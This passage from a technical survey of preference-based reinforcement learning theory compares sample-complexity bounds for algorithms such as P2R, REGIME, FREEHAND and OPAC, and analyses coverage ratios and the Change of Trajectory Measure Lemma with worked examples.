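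For whole trajectories they therefore use the OMLE algorithm, which keeps every model of the transitions that fits the data reasonably well and plays the best policy under the most favourable one. It tolerates errors of about ε/√d_R, which brings the number of comparisons to about d_R³/(α²ε²). The number of episodes depends on a measure of how complex the transitions are, which is polynomial in S, A and H for small state spaces. They do not state the exponents, so we cannot tell from the theorem how fast the number of episodes grows with the horizon. In a version of OMLE built for comparisons, the number of comparisons grows linearly with d_R instead of cubically (with an extra factor for the size of the reward class), but the learner needs more comparisons when transitions are complex.

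### The judge that the reduction needs

P2R has to know the link function, because it inverts it. Wang and colleagues show why with three final states whose comparisons come out at 70% for the first over the second, 80% for the second over the third and 90.3% for the first over the third. A logistic link explains these numbers if the rewards are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link made of straight lines explains them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let the learner choose between the second state for certain and a gamble with a 61% chance of the first state and a 39% chance of the third. The gamble is worth −0.02 under the first explanation and +0.005 under the second, so the best action depends on a link that no number of comparisons of these states can reveal. (The paper prints the two chances the other way round, which would make the safe option better in both cases.)

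The judge must also answer the same question m times independently. People asked twice about the same two trajectories tend to repeat their first answer, and repeated answers do not average out their errors. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about an extension in which the judge ranks several copies of the same trajectories at once, but it also applies to the basic method.

Comparing every trajectory with one reference brings back the problem of the flat link. For a logistic link, α can shrink exponentially with H. Since a random policy produces the reference, the actual differences in return may be smaller than the worst case. In the chain, a reference return of 5 differs from every other return by at most 5, so one over the slope is at most 150 instead of 22,000. This bound still grows exponentially with the number of rooms. Wang and colleagues conjectured that a local measure of the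 slope could replace α and weaken the dependence on H. The staged opponents of Chen, Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential growth, but only for single responses.

If preferences are cyclic, as with the dice, no set of rewards explains them, so P2R has nothing to recover. Wang and colleagues instead look for a von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. With the three dice policies, choosing one at random is such a winner. When the judge looks only at the final state, the learner can find a von Neumann winner by having two copies of an algorithm play against each other. The algorithm must be able to handle changing rewards, because each copy's reward depends on what the other does. This method takes about H³S²A/ε² comparisons, with no factor of κ, and needs no link function.

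### Exploring first and asking later

P2R and the method of Pacchiano and colleagues both need a judge who is available throughout learning. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect all the trajectories before asking the first question. Their algorithm, REGIME, assumes that the reward at each step is linear in d known features, and proceeds in this order:

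1. It explores without any reward until it has a good model of the transitions.
2. Using the model, it picks the two policies whose difference in average features its list of pairs covers least, adds them to the list, and repeats this N times.
3. It runs every pair of policies once in the real environment.
4. The judge compares the N pairs of trajectories, in any order or in parallel.
5. It fits the rewards by maximum likelihood and returns the best policy according to the model.

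Step 2 needs no answers from the judge, because how well the list covers a difference depends only on the features. The learner can therefore reuse the trajectories for a second judge with different preferences.

REGIME needs fewer comparisons than the earlier algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, but just as many trajectory pairs. Leaving out powers of H and the limits on feature and weight lengths, Zhan and colleagues report that the earlier algorithm needs (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² trajectory pairs, each with a comparison, while REGIME needs only κ²d²/ε² comparisons. With 1,000 states, ten actions, five features and κ = 5, S²Ad is 50 million and κ²d² is 625. The advantage is much smaller when every state-action pair has its own reward. Then d is SA, and REGIME reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about 1 + S/κ², which is roughly five with 100 states and κ = 5.

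Including the omitted factors, the number of comparisons is of order κ²B²R⁴H⁵d²/ε², where R bounds the length of the features at one step and B bounds the length of the weights. The paper defines κ with 2r_max in the exponent, where r_max is the largest possible return, but the slope of the logistic function gives r_max, which a later passage of the paper uses. Either way, the bound is exponential in the horizon if returns can reach H and γ = 1. The learner also chooses every pair in advance, so it cannot look for close ones.

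In a variant for the kind of linear transitions that Cassel and colleagues assume, the numbers of trajectories and comparisons do not depend on the number of states.

Wang and colleagues object to learning the rewards first. They argue that, unless good data already exist, collecting trajectories that cover everything is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself, whereas P2R explores only where the learning algorithm directs it. REGIME's trajectory count supports this, since it contains a factor of S² where the best algorithms for per-step feedback have only S. The extra trajectories may still be worth collecting if the environment is a fast simulator and the judge is a person.

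### The bounds on one scale

The table converts these results to the same units. Returns are at most 1 and each reward is at most 1/H. S is the number of states at a single step, transitions may change from step to step, and every combination of step, state and action has its own reward, so d is HSA in total (SA per step for REGIME). The judge is the dull one, with γ = 1 on this scale and κ of about 5. Setting the average loss per round to ε turns a regret bound into a count. The bounds in the second column are from the papers; those in the last column are converted from them and leave out logarithms and terms that matter only for large ε.

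| Result | Published bound | Comparisons or labels (converted) |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lower bound | SA/ε² | HSA/ε² |
| Xu and colleagues, target accuracy | H²SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
| Xu and colleagues, every episode | HS²A/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, known transitions | regret (κ + BW)d√T | (κ² + SA)H²S²A²/ε² |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, unknown transitions | regret κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2) S√(AdT) | (κ²H²S²A² + H⁶S³A²)/ε² |
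| Wang and colleagues, P2R with OMLE | d_R³/(α²ε²) | κ²H³S³A³/ε² |
| Zhan and colleagues | κ²B²R⁴H⁵d²/ε² | κ²H³S³A³/ε² |
| Chatterji and colleagues | regret d³√(κdN) | κH⁷S⁷A⁷/ε², with ε in probability of success |

The row for unknown transitions may be too low because it follows the simplified theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues, which leaves out B and W. Their κ can also exceed 5, as can the κ of Chatterji and colleagues, because both papers allow any weight vector up to a given length, including some that would produce returns above 1.

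The two algorithms of Xu and colleagues come closest to the lower bound in S and A, but their comparisons are the easiest kind, since the judge sees two endings from the same state and never has to weigh different beginnings. Among methods that compare complete trajectories with unknown transitions, the lowest power of H is H³. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) obtain the same power for learning online from totals on this scale, with a coverage factor in place of powers of S and A. The known upper bounds therefore do not suggest that replacing totals with comparisons adds another power of the horizon when the judge is this insensitive to differences between totals. A factor of H² remains between the best algorithms and the lower bound.

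## What a fixed dataset must cover

A learner with a fixed dataset has only the recorded trajectories and the judge's answers about them. Unlike a learner that runs its own episodes, it cannot try an action to get more data about it. The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the recorded trajectories, and the target policy is the one the learner is meant to match, usually the best policy. If the behaviour policy never did what the target policy does, the data may not show how good the target is. Guarantees for fixed datasets therefore include some measure of how well the data cover the target.

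Theorists use two measures of coverage, which can differ by a factor exponential in the horizon. Two papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about which one matters for trajectory comparisons.

### Two coverage ratios

Let d_h^π(s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and let P_π(τ) be the probability that it produces the whole trajectory τ. For a target policy π and a behaviour policy μ, the state-action coverage is

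C_sa = the largest value of d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^μ(s, a) over all steps, states and actions,

and the trajectory coverage is

C_traj = the largest value of P_π(τ) / P_μ(τ) over all trajectories.

Both ratios are at least 1, and larger values mean worse coverage. If the target policy sometimes does something that the behaviour policy never does, the ratio is infinite.

In a chain of 20 rooms with two levers each, a behaviour policy that chooses by coin flip pulls the rewarding lever half the time in every room. The target policy always pulls it, so C_sa is 2. The behaviour policy produces the target's complete trajectory with probability (1/2)²⁰, so C_traj is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 trajectories. About 1,000 of them include the rewarding pull in any given room, but the chance that at least one includes it in all 20 rooms is about 0.2%.

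C_traj grows so quickly because it is a product. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves the ratio π(a|s) / μ(a|s) multiplied over all the steps. Even a behaviour policy that picks the target's action 90% of the time has a C_traj of about 8 after 20 steps and 38,000 after a hundred, while C_sa in the chain stays at 1.1. Zhan and colleagues, in their paper on fixed datasets, state that for any C there are problems with a C_sa of C and a C_traj of C^H. (The example in their proof actually makes C_traj infinite, but a behaviour policy that picks the target's action with probability 1/C in every room of the chain gives the stated values.)

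C_sa can never exceed C_traj. As Jia and colleagues explain, the probability of visiting a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that pass through it. If no trajectory is more than C_traj times as likely under the target policy as in the data, no state-action pair can be either.

The gap between the two depends on whether different histories lead to the same state. In the chain, every trajectory passes through room 7, so the data about room 7 come from trajectories with many different lever choices in the other rooms. If each sequence of levers led to its own room instead, the last room and the last lever would identify the whole trajectory, and C_sa would also be 1,048,576.

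### Planning for the worst plausible rewards

The method of Zhan and colleagues, called FREEHAND, works as follows when the learner knows the transition probabilities:

1. It fits a reward function to the judge's answers by maximum likelihood.
2. It keeps every candidate reward function whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the best. These are the plausible reward functions.
3. It scores each policy by the smallest advantage that the policy has, under any plausible reward function, over a fixed reference distribution of trajectories.
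4. It returns the policy with the highest score.

Written out, the score of a policy π is

min over plausible r of [average return of π under r − average return of the reference under r].

The reference is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in return. Without it, a policy's worst-case return would partly depend on how far the candidate reward functions allow all returns to shift down together. Subtracting the reference's average return cancels this shift. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that generated one side of the comparisons as the reference.

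Scoring each policy by its worst case makes the learner less likely to choose policies that the data cover poorly. Suppose one policy's advantage over the reference is estimated at 2 ± 0.3 and another's at 3 ± 3. A learner that used the best-fitting rewards would choose the second policy. FREEHAND scores them at 1.7 and 0, so it chooses the first.

This rule also guarantees that the learner does no worse than the reference if the true reward function is among the plausible ones. A policy that reproduces the reference has an advantage of 0 under every reward function, so the returned policy must score at least 0, and its true advantage is at least its score.

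The guarantee for the target policy follows in the same way. The returned policy's true advantage is at least its own score, which is at least the target's score. The returned policy therefore falls short of the target by at most the target's true advantage minus the target's score. That difference depends only on how well the data cover the target, so poor coverage of other policies doesn't matter.

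Turning this into a number of comparisons requires a third measure of coverage, C_r. For each candidate reward function, divide its error about the target's advantage over the reference by its root-mean-square error about the return differences of pairs in the data. C_r is the largest value of this ratio. Zhan and colleagues prove that FREEHAND comes within ε of the target after about

C_r² κ² log(size of the reward class) / ε²

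comparisons, where κ is the flatness constant. If the reference is the distribution of the second trajectory in each pair, C_r² is at most C_traj, measured against the policy behind the first. It can be that large if the return may be any function of the trajectory, because a reward function can then be right about every trajectory except the target's.

When the return is a sum of per-step rewards, C_r² can be much smaller. In the 20-room chain with coin-flip data, suppose a candidate misjudges the difference between the two levers in room h by e_h. The reference pulls the rewarding lever half the time, so the candidate's error about the target's advantage is Σ e_h/2. Two random trajectories differ in a given room half the time, so the mean squared error on pairs in the data is Σ e_h²/2. The ratio of the squared advantage error to this mean squared error is largest when all the e_h are equal,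 which gives C_r² = H/2. For 20 rooms this is 10, while C_traj is more than a million. The method therefore does not need the target's trajectory to appear in these data.

If the transitions are unknown, the learner also keeps a set of plausible transition models and takes the worst case over both sets. State-action coverage is enough for estimating the transitions, because the learner observes each one separately. Finding the policy with the best worst-case score is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version that replaces the hard limit on plausibility with a penalty. The learner then takes gradient steps on the policy to raise the score and on the reward function to lower it.

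### A dataset that reveals nothing

Coin-flip data are a favourable case. Zhan and colleagues prove that a small C_sa does not guarantee that the learner can find a good policy, even when the return is a sum of per-step rewards and the learner has unlimited data.

Their example has a single state and two actions, a and b, and only the last two steps give any reward. In the data, the last two actions are always a then b, or b then a. Suppose each order makes up half the dataset. The reward function either gives 1 for a and 0 for b at both steps, or the reverse.

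| Last two actions | Share of the data | Return if a earns 1 | Return if b earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a, b | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| b, a | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| b, b | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every trajectory in the data has a return of 1 under both reward functions. The judge therefore chooses at random in every comparison, and no number of comparisons can help the learner distinguish the two functions. The distinction matters because the best policy under one is the worst under the other. For any policy, the values under the two reward functions add up to 2, and the best possible value under each is 2. The losses therefore also add up to 2, so the learner must lose at least 1 under at least one of the reward functions.

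Each action appears in half the trajectories at each of the last two steps, so C_sa is 2, the same as for coin flips. C_traj is infinite because the target's trajectory never occurs. The same failure occurs with C_sa = C for any C ≥ 2 if the shares are 1/C and 1 − 1/C instead of one half. For C between 1 and 2, Zhan and colleagues start some episodes in a second state, where the data are adequate, and the unavoidable loss shrinks in proportion to C − 1.

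In terms of visit counts, the only comparison that could reveal anything is between the two kinds of trajectory. It measures

[r₁(a) − r₁(b)] − [r₂(a) − r₂(b)],

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at the last two steps. This is 1 − 1 if a earns the reward and −1 + 1 if b does, so it is zero either way. To choose between a, a and b, b, the learner needs the sum of the two brackets, but the data contain only their difference.

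These data are useless because each label covers the sum of two steps whose actions always vary together. The judge's noise is not the cause, since a learner given exact total rewards would receive a 1 after every episode and learn just as little. Per-step rewards would reveal the answer after one episode.

The same paper also proves that if C_traj can be as large as C, some problems need a number of comparisons proportional to C. In the example used for the proof when C is at least 2, one trajectory uses a throughout and makes up 1/C of the data, and another uses b throughout and makes up the rest. The first has a slightly higher or slightly lower return than the second. Only pairs with one trajectory of each kind are informative, and these make up at most 2/C of all pairs, so detecting a difference of ε takes about C/ε² comparisons. But C_sa also equals C in this example, so the theorem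 does not establish which of the two ratios matters. The case against C_sa rests on the example with a, b and b, a.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the dependence on C_traj cannot be relaxed to C_sa without further assumptions, for instance about the structure of the rewards. Requiring the return to be a sum of per-step rewards is not enough, because their example already meets that requirement. One sufficient assumption concerns how the trajectories were collected.

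### Why state-action coverage can be enough

Jia and colleagues assume that a single Markov policy generated all the data, meaning one whose choices depend only on the current state and step. They also scale returns to be at most 1. The learner sees total rewards and fits per-step rewards to them by least squares. For every policy π, the error in the value that the fitted rewards assign to π is then at most of order

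√(H³ × C_sa × log|R| / n),

where n is the number of trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and C_sa measures how well the data cover π. C_traj does not appear, so the number of trajectories needed grows as a power of H instead of exponentially, provided that C_sa itself stays moderate. (The exact power is a separate question, which later work has settled for total rewards.)

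With such a bound, a learner can reuse existing algorithms for per-step feedback. It fits rewards on half of the dataset, uses them to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and runs any standard algorithm on the result. Because the learner fixes the rewards before choosing a policy, the data must cover every policy that the algorithm might return. This can be much harder than covering only the target. If the behaviour policy pulls the right lever 90% of the time in every room, C_sa is 1.1 for the target but 10 for a policy that always pulls the wrong lever. Jia and colleagues also give a version that plans for the worst plausible model, as FREEHAND does, and needs coverage only of the best policy.

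### The Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma

The bound depends on a lemma about errors that cancel. Let f(s, a) be the error in the fitted reward for a state-action pair, and let f(τ) be the sum of these errors along a trajectory. Least squares makes f(τ)² small on average in the data, but the individual errors can still be large, because an error of +0.5 at one step can cancel an error of −0.5 at another. A target policy that combines the steps differently might have a large total error, as happens with a, a in the example above.

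Jia and colleagues prove that if the behaviour policy μ is Markov, then for any policy π,

average of f(τ)² under π ≤ 7,425 × H³ × C_sa × average of f(τ)² under μ.

The proof splits trajectories through a state s into a prefix, which is everything before the learner reaches s, and a suffix, which is everything from s onwards. Under a Markov policy, what happens after s does not depend on how the learner got there, so the prefix and suffix errors on these trajectories are independent. Two independent errors can cancel reliably only if each is nearly constant. If the suffix error were +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, no independent prefix error could cancel it in more than half of the episodes.

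The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. Call a state good if, in at least two thirds of the episodes that pass through it, the prefix error is close to some number g(s) and the suffix error is close to −g(s). When an episode passes through a state that isn't good, its total error has a substantial chance of being large. Large total errors are rare in the data, so visits to such states must be rare too.
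2. Suppose the learner moves from one good state s to another good state s′ by taking action a. The error up to s is about g(s) and the error up to s′ is about g(s′), so the error f(s, a) must be close to g(s′) − g(s). Moves that break this rule are also rare in the data.
3. At each step, the target policy makes any particular move at most C_sa times as often as the behaviour policy. Adding up over H steps, the probability that the target makes a bad move anywhere is at most about H × C_sa times the largest probability of a bad move at a single step in the data.
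4. If the target makes no bad moves, its total error is a sum of differences g(s′) − g(s) in which all the intermediate terms cancel. Only the small discrepancies remain, and there are H of them.

The probability that the target's total error exceeds some η is at most 33 × H × C_sa times the probability that the total error in the data exceeds η/(15H). Squared errors can therefore grow by a factor of (15H)² × 33 × H × C_sa = 7,425 × H³ × C_sa. One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the target can make a bad move, and the other two come from squaring the accumulated discrepancies.

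The function g plays the role of the potential in reward shaping, and the lemma is an approximate version of the earlier result that any change comparisons cannot detect must be a potential. When total errors are small across data from a Markov policy, the per-step errors must be close to a potential on the moves the data cover, and such errors do little harm to a covered target.

The lemma is valuable because it rules out exponential growth, but its constants are too large to give a useful sample size. In the 20-room chain with coin-flip data, the worst possible growth in squared error is exactly H + 1, or 21. H³ × C_sa is 16,000, and the full expression with its constant is about 119 million, which is worse than the bound of 1,048,576 from C_traj alone. The lemma gives a smaller number than C_traj only for chains of 29 or more rooms.

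### From total rewards to comparisons

Fitting rewards to comparisons controls the error in the difference between two returns, but the lemma is about the total along one trajectory. Jia and colleagues therefore join the two trajectories in a pair. In an imaginary environment with 2H steps, the learner plays the first trajectory, goes back to the start and plays the second with the sign of every reward reversed, so the total reward is the difference between the two returns. The behaviour policy in this environment is still Markov, so the lemma applies with 2H in place of H, which multiplies the bound by 8.

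The error bound for comparisons depends on H and C_sa in the same way as the bound for total rewards, but it has an additional flat-link factor of V_max e^(2V_max), where V_max is the largest possible return. If the learner plays the policy that is best under the fitted rewards, the data must cover both that policy and the true best one.

The lemma also applies to direct preference optimisation. The goal here is a policy with a high return that does not stray too far from the reference policy π_ref that generated the data. Each trajectory therefore counts for its return minus a penalty of β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)), where β sets the strength of the penalty and π(τ) is the product of the probabilities of the actions taken. With deterministic transitions, the best policy under this objective produces each trajectory with probability proportional to π_ref(τ) × e^(R(τ)/β). Solving for the return gives

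R(τ) = β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) + a constant.

Any candidate policy implies a return for every trajectory, up to a constant that cancels in comparisons. The learner puts these returns into the Bradley–Terry model and picks the policy that makes the judge's answers most probable.

Most earlier bounds for methods of this kind relied on a change of measure over whole trajectories, which can cost a factor of C_traj. But the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the implied return is

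β Σ log(π(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h)),

which has one term per step. The lemma therefore applies, and Jia and colleagues obtain the same form of bound as before, using the largest C_sa of any policy under consideration.

The improvement can be small. In language model training, the state is usually the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues point out that C_sa is then essentially as large as C_traj, because no two histories lead to the same state. They expect the gain in settings such as robotics, where many histories do. Their theorem also assumes that log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) lies between −V_max/β and V_max/β for every trajectory and every candidate policy. This already limits C_traj to e^(V_max/β), which is about 22,000 if V_max is 1 and β is 0.1. Replacing C_traj with C_sa therefore helps most when β is small.

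### One behaviour policy or several

The theorems of Zhan and colleagues and Jia and colleagues are compatible because they allow different datasets. Zhan and colleagues let the data come from any distribution over trajectories, while the lemma of Jia and colleagues requires data from a single Markov policy. In the one-state example, a Markov policy's action probabilities can depend only on the step, so its last two actions are independent. If it picks each action half the time at both steps, a quarter of its trajectories end in a, a. To produce only the endings a, b and b, a, the last action would have to depend on the previous one.

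| How the data arise | a, a | a, b | b, a | b, b | C_sa | C_traj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Markov policy that flips a coin at each step | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| The example of Zhan and colleagues | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 | infinite |

With the coin-flip data, the learner soon identifies which action earns the reward. In five of every eight pairs, the two trajectories contain different numbers of a's, and a Bradley–Terry judge with γ = 1 prefers the better trajectory in about 76% of those pairs. After 40 comparisons, the majority answer is wrong less than 1% of the time.

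A dataset can be uninformative even if every trajectory comes from a Markov policy. Neither paper states this, but it follows from the example. Suppose one deterministic Markov policy always ends with a then b, and another always ends with b then a. Taking half the trajectories from each gives the uninformative dataset in the example. Each policy generates whole trajectories, so the first of the two actions determines the second across the dataset, even though neither policy's choices depend on past actions.

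Pooled data of this kind can arise unintentionally. Ren and Xie's algorithm returns a mixture of policies, which is run by picking one at random before each episode and following it to the end. A dataset collected with that mixture would violate the algorithm's own assumption that a single Markov policy generated all the data.

Theories of per-step feedback can be less strict about the data. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) allows any distribution over state-action pairs that satisfies a coverage condition, and *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the behaviour policy depend on the interaction history. A learner in the one-state example can handle actions that vary together when every step has its own reward.

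Pooling does no serious harm if one of the policies covers the target by itself. If both trajectories come from this policy in a fraction w of the pairs, the average squared error over the whole dataset is at least w times the average over those pairs, so the lemma still holds with C_sa/w in place of C_sa. Pooling is risky when the policies cover the target only in combination. In the example, one policy takes a at the second-to-last step and the other takes it at the last step, but neither takes it at both.

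Comparing an expert with a beginner can also be safe, although two policies are involved. If every pair contains one independent trajectory from each, the joined trajectory follows the expert for the first H steps and the beginner for the rest. Its behaviour still depends only on the state and the step, so the lemma applies. With the beginner's trajectories as the reference and per-step rewards, the lemma shows that C_r² is at most of order H³ × C_sa, where C_sa measures how well the expert's trajectories cover the target. FREEHAND, the method of Zhan and colleagues, then needs only state-action coverage, and only for the target policy.

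Anyone still collecting data can avoid the problem by randomising at every step instead of once per episode. In each state, the new behaviour policy picks each action as often as the pool of policies does in that state at that step. It visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the pool, so C_sa does not change, but its choices no longer depend on which policy was drawn for the episode. In the example, a single policy that flips a coin at each step replaces the two deterministic policies.

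If there are few enough states, the learner can test an existing dataset directly by subtracting the reference's average visit counts from the target's expected visit counts and checking whether the result is a linear combination of the count differences between pairs in the data. In the pooled example, the data contain only the difference (1, −1, −1, 1) and its negative, with entries for a and b at the second-to-last step followed by a and b at the last. The target that ends in a, a differs from the average trajectory by (½, −½, ½, −½), which is orthogonal to both differences in the data, so no number of answers could help. When a target passes this test, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's coverage measure for linear rewards also shows how many comparisons it needs, apart from the effect of the link. Neither calculation uses the judge's answers, so the learner can do both before asking for any.

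## The smallest possible price of one label per trajectory

The lemma of Jia and colleagues shows that the amount of data needed does not grow exponentially with the horizon H when a single Markov policy generated the data, but it doesn't determine which power of H is needed. Ren and Xie prove that H⁴ is enough for total rewards, ignoring logarithms, and that some problems require it. Since the corresponding lower bound for per-step feedback is H³, they conclude that having only one label per trajectory increases the data needed by a factor of H. However, on the chain of rooms used in their proof, this factor can be H², H or 1, depending on how noisy the labels are.

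### A pessimistic critic

Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, learns from recorded trajectories that each have one total-reward label. OPAC maintains a current policy, and in each round it looks for a critic f and a reward function r. The critic rates each action by the total reward that should follow if the learner takes it and then keeps to the current policy. The reward function fills in the per-step rewards missing from the data. Each round has two steps:

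1. OPAC picks the critic and the reward function that together minimise advantage + β × (Bellman error) + β × (label error), where β is a fixed weight.
2. In every state, it multiplies the probability of each action by e^(f/η), where η is another constant, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Actions with high ratings become more likely.

The advantage estimates how much better the current policy is than the behaviour policy. At each recorded step, OPAC averages the critic's ratings of the actions the current policy might choose and subtracts the rating of the action in the data. It sums these differences over the steps and averages over the dataset. In the ten-room chain with coin-flip data, an accurate critic of the best policy gives a difference of 1 in half of the recorded rooms. The advantage is therefore 5, which is the difference between the best policy's value of 10 and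 the coin-flip policy's value of 5.

Minimising the advantage makes the current policy look as bad as possible, and the two error terms keep the critic and the rewards close to the data. The Bellman error measures how far the critic's rating at each step is from the reward at that step plus the average rating one step later. The label error is the mean squared difference between the labels and the summed rewards. FREEHAND also plans for the worst case, but it uses hard limits and a model of the transitions, while OPAC uses penalties and a critic.

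OPAC returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds. With at least as many rounds as trajectories, its loss against the target policy is at most of order H²√(C_sa/n), where n is the number of trajectories. It therefore needs about

H⁴ × C_sa / ε²

trajectories, and the data have to cover only the target policy. The theorem assumes that the true rewards are among the candidates. It also assumes that the class of critics is rich enough to contain the exact one-step update of any critic, for every policy and every candidate reward function. The bound covers the amount of data, not the computation, and step 1 is a joint search over all critics and reward functions.

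### Where the upper bound gets its powers of H

To bound the damage from wrong rewards, Ren and Xie use a sharper version of the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma, which Yuan, Chen and colleagues published in 2025. If f(τ) now stands for the total error in the fitted rewards along a trajectory, then

(average of f(τ) under π)² ≤ H × C_sa × average of f(τ)² under μ.

The left side is now the square of an average, whereas in the original lemma it was the average of a square. This is enough for learning because a policy's value depends only on average returns. In the chain of 20 rooms with coin-flip data, the new factor is 40, compared with 119 million from the original lemma and a true worst case of 21.

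The proof of the upper bound has three main sources of statistical error. In the table, |R|, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate reward functions, critics and policies.

| Source of error | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|
| Fitting rewards to the labels | H³ C_sa log\|R\| / ε² |
| Making the critic's ratings consistent | H⁴ C_sa log(\|Π\| \|R\| \|F\|) / ε² |
| Estimating the advantage | H⁴ log(\|Π\| \|F\|) / ε² |

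The H⁴ in the theorem comes from the two terms that involve the critic. Fitting rewards to the labels contributes only H³ times the logarithm of the number of candidates. This logarithm can grow with H, as it does in the lower bound.

### A chain with hidden good levers

For the lower bound, Ren and Xie use a chain with one state and two levers per room. In each room, the good lever has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other has (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is a small gap. A hidden sequence determines which lever is good in each room. The behaviour policy chooses each lever with probability 1/2, so C_sa is 2.

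The label is H with probability R(τ)/H and 0 otherwise. Each wrong lever lowers the chance that the label is H by Δ/H, which is 0.04 percentage points when H = 100 and Δ = 0.04. For a single room, the learner needs about six million labels to bring the standard error down to the size of this shift.

The proof turns this into a bound on every possible learner:

1. Ren and Xie pick at least e^(H/8) hidden sequences, any two of which differ in at least H/8 rooms. A standard result in coding theory guarantees that such a set exists. Identifying one sequence from this set takes at least H/8 units of information, measured in natural logarithms.
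2. Two sequences imply slightly different chances of a pass for each trajectory. If they differ in d rooms, the squared difference between these chances is d × (Δ/H)² on average. One label therefore provides at most 8Δ²/H units of information for telling two sequences apart, even if they differ in every room.
3. Setting Δ = H/(16√n) limits all n labels together to H/32 units, a quarter of what the learner needs.
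4. Fano's inequality limits how reliably anyone can identify a secret from too little information. Here it implies that the learner gets at least H/32 rooms wrong on average, for some hidden sequence. A policy loses at least Δ/2 in each of these rooms.

Multiplying the number of wrong rooms by the loss in each gives an expected loss of at least H²/(1024√n). Achieving a loss of ε therefore requires at least H⁴/(1024²ε²) trajectories.

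The theorem's constant is very loose. The theorem requires at least 64H² trajectories, or 640,000 when H = 100, and at that number it guarantees only that the loss is at least 0.012. A simple learner that estimates each room's gap separately would lose up to about 2. The theorem is therefore useful for its exponent of H but not for estimating how much data to collect.

### How closely the two bounds match

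Ren and Xie describe the upper and lower bounds as matching in H, n and C_sa, up to logarithmic factors. They don't prove the match in C_sa, because C_sa is 2 throughout the lower bound, but it is plausible. Suppose one lever in each room has a known reward, and the behaviour policy pulls the other only a fraction 1/C of the time. Then only n/C labels reflect the unknown lever, so the number of trajectories the learner needs grows in proportion to C.

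The logarithms matter more, because the chain has 2^H possible hidden sequences, which makes log|R| about 0.69H. This raises the first row of the earlier table to H⁴ and the second to at least H⁵. OPAC's guarantee is therefore worse than H⁴ by at least a factor of H on the problem used to prove the lower bound. If each step has S states, each with its own good lever, log|R| grows to about 0.69HS.

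The size of the candidate class also affects the lower bound. If the learner only had to decide between two hidden sequences that differ in every room, the same argument would give a lower bound of H³/ε² trajectories instead of H⁴/ε². The extra factor of H comes from having to learn a separate fact about each of the H rooms from the labels.

### One factor of H or two

For per-step feedback, Ren and Xie take their H³/ε² from *Policy Finetuning* (2021). The full lower bound there is of order

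H³ × S × min(C, A) / ε²,

where C measures how well a reference policy covers the best policy. It holds even for learners that can run their own episodes as well as use the reference policy. For fixed datasets, it implies H³SC/ε² when C lies between 2 and roughly the number of actions.

Ren and Xie attribute the additional factor of H for total rewards to the purely statistical effect of compressing H rewards into one label. They argue that exploration, unknown transitions and poor coverage cannot explain it, because their chain has none of these problems.

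But the H³ and H⁴ bounds come from different environments. The H³ bound relies on transitions that are hard to learn. The chain has none, so a per-step learner needs only about H²/ε² trajectories there. Having one label per trajectory therefore multiplies the number of trajectories needed by H if we compare the worst case for each kind of feedback, and by H² if we keep the chain and change only the feedback.

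### The same chain under four kinds of feedback

The second comparison can show what determines the disadvantage of having one label per trajectory. The learner uses the same coin-flip data to estimate the gap between the levers in each room, then pulls the lever that looks better. The estimated gap has standard error s, and the expected loss is H × Δ × (the probability of pulling the wrong lever).

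Mistakes are common but small when Δ is much smaller than s, and they become larger but rarer as Δ grows. The loss is largest when Δ is about 0.75s, where the learner picks the wrong lever 23% of the time and loses about 0.17Hs in total. To guarantee a loss of at most ε, the learner therefore needs a standard error of about 5.9ε/H.

How quickly the standard error falls depends on the feedback:

- **Per-step rewards.** Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, with a variance of about 1/4. Each lever in a room appears in n/2 trajectories, so the difference between the two average rewards has a variance of 1/n.
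- **Totals with independent noise.** The total is the sum of H such rewards and has a variance of about H/4. The variance of the estimated gap is H/n. (Regression removes the variation due to the levers in other rooms.)
- **All-or-nothing totals.** The label is 0 or H, with a variance of about H²/4, so the variance of the estimated gap is H²/n.
- **Bradley–Terry comparisons.** When two returns are close, one answer is worth a measurement of their difference with variance 4/γ². The two trajectories use different levers in a given room in only half of the pairs, so n comparisons give a variance of 8/(γ²n).

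Setting each variance equal to (5.9ε/H)² and solving for n gives the third column of the table. In the last two rows, n is the number of comparisons, each of which uses two trajectories.

| Feedback | Variance of the estimated gap | Number needed | With H = 100, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step rewards | 1/n | 0.03 H²/ε² | 290 |
| Totals, independent noise | H/n | 0.03 H³/ε² | 29,000 |
| Totals, all-or-nothing | H²/n | 0.03 H⁴/ε² | 2.9 million |
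| Comparisons, γ = 1 | 8/n | 0.23 H²/ε² | 2,300 |
| Comparisons, γ = 1/H | 8H²/n | 0.23 H⁴/ε² | 23 million |

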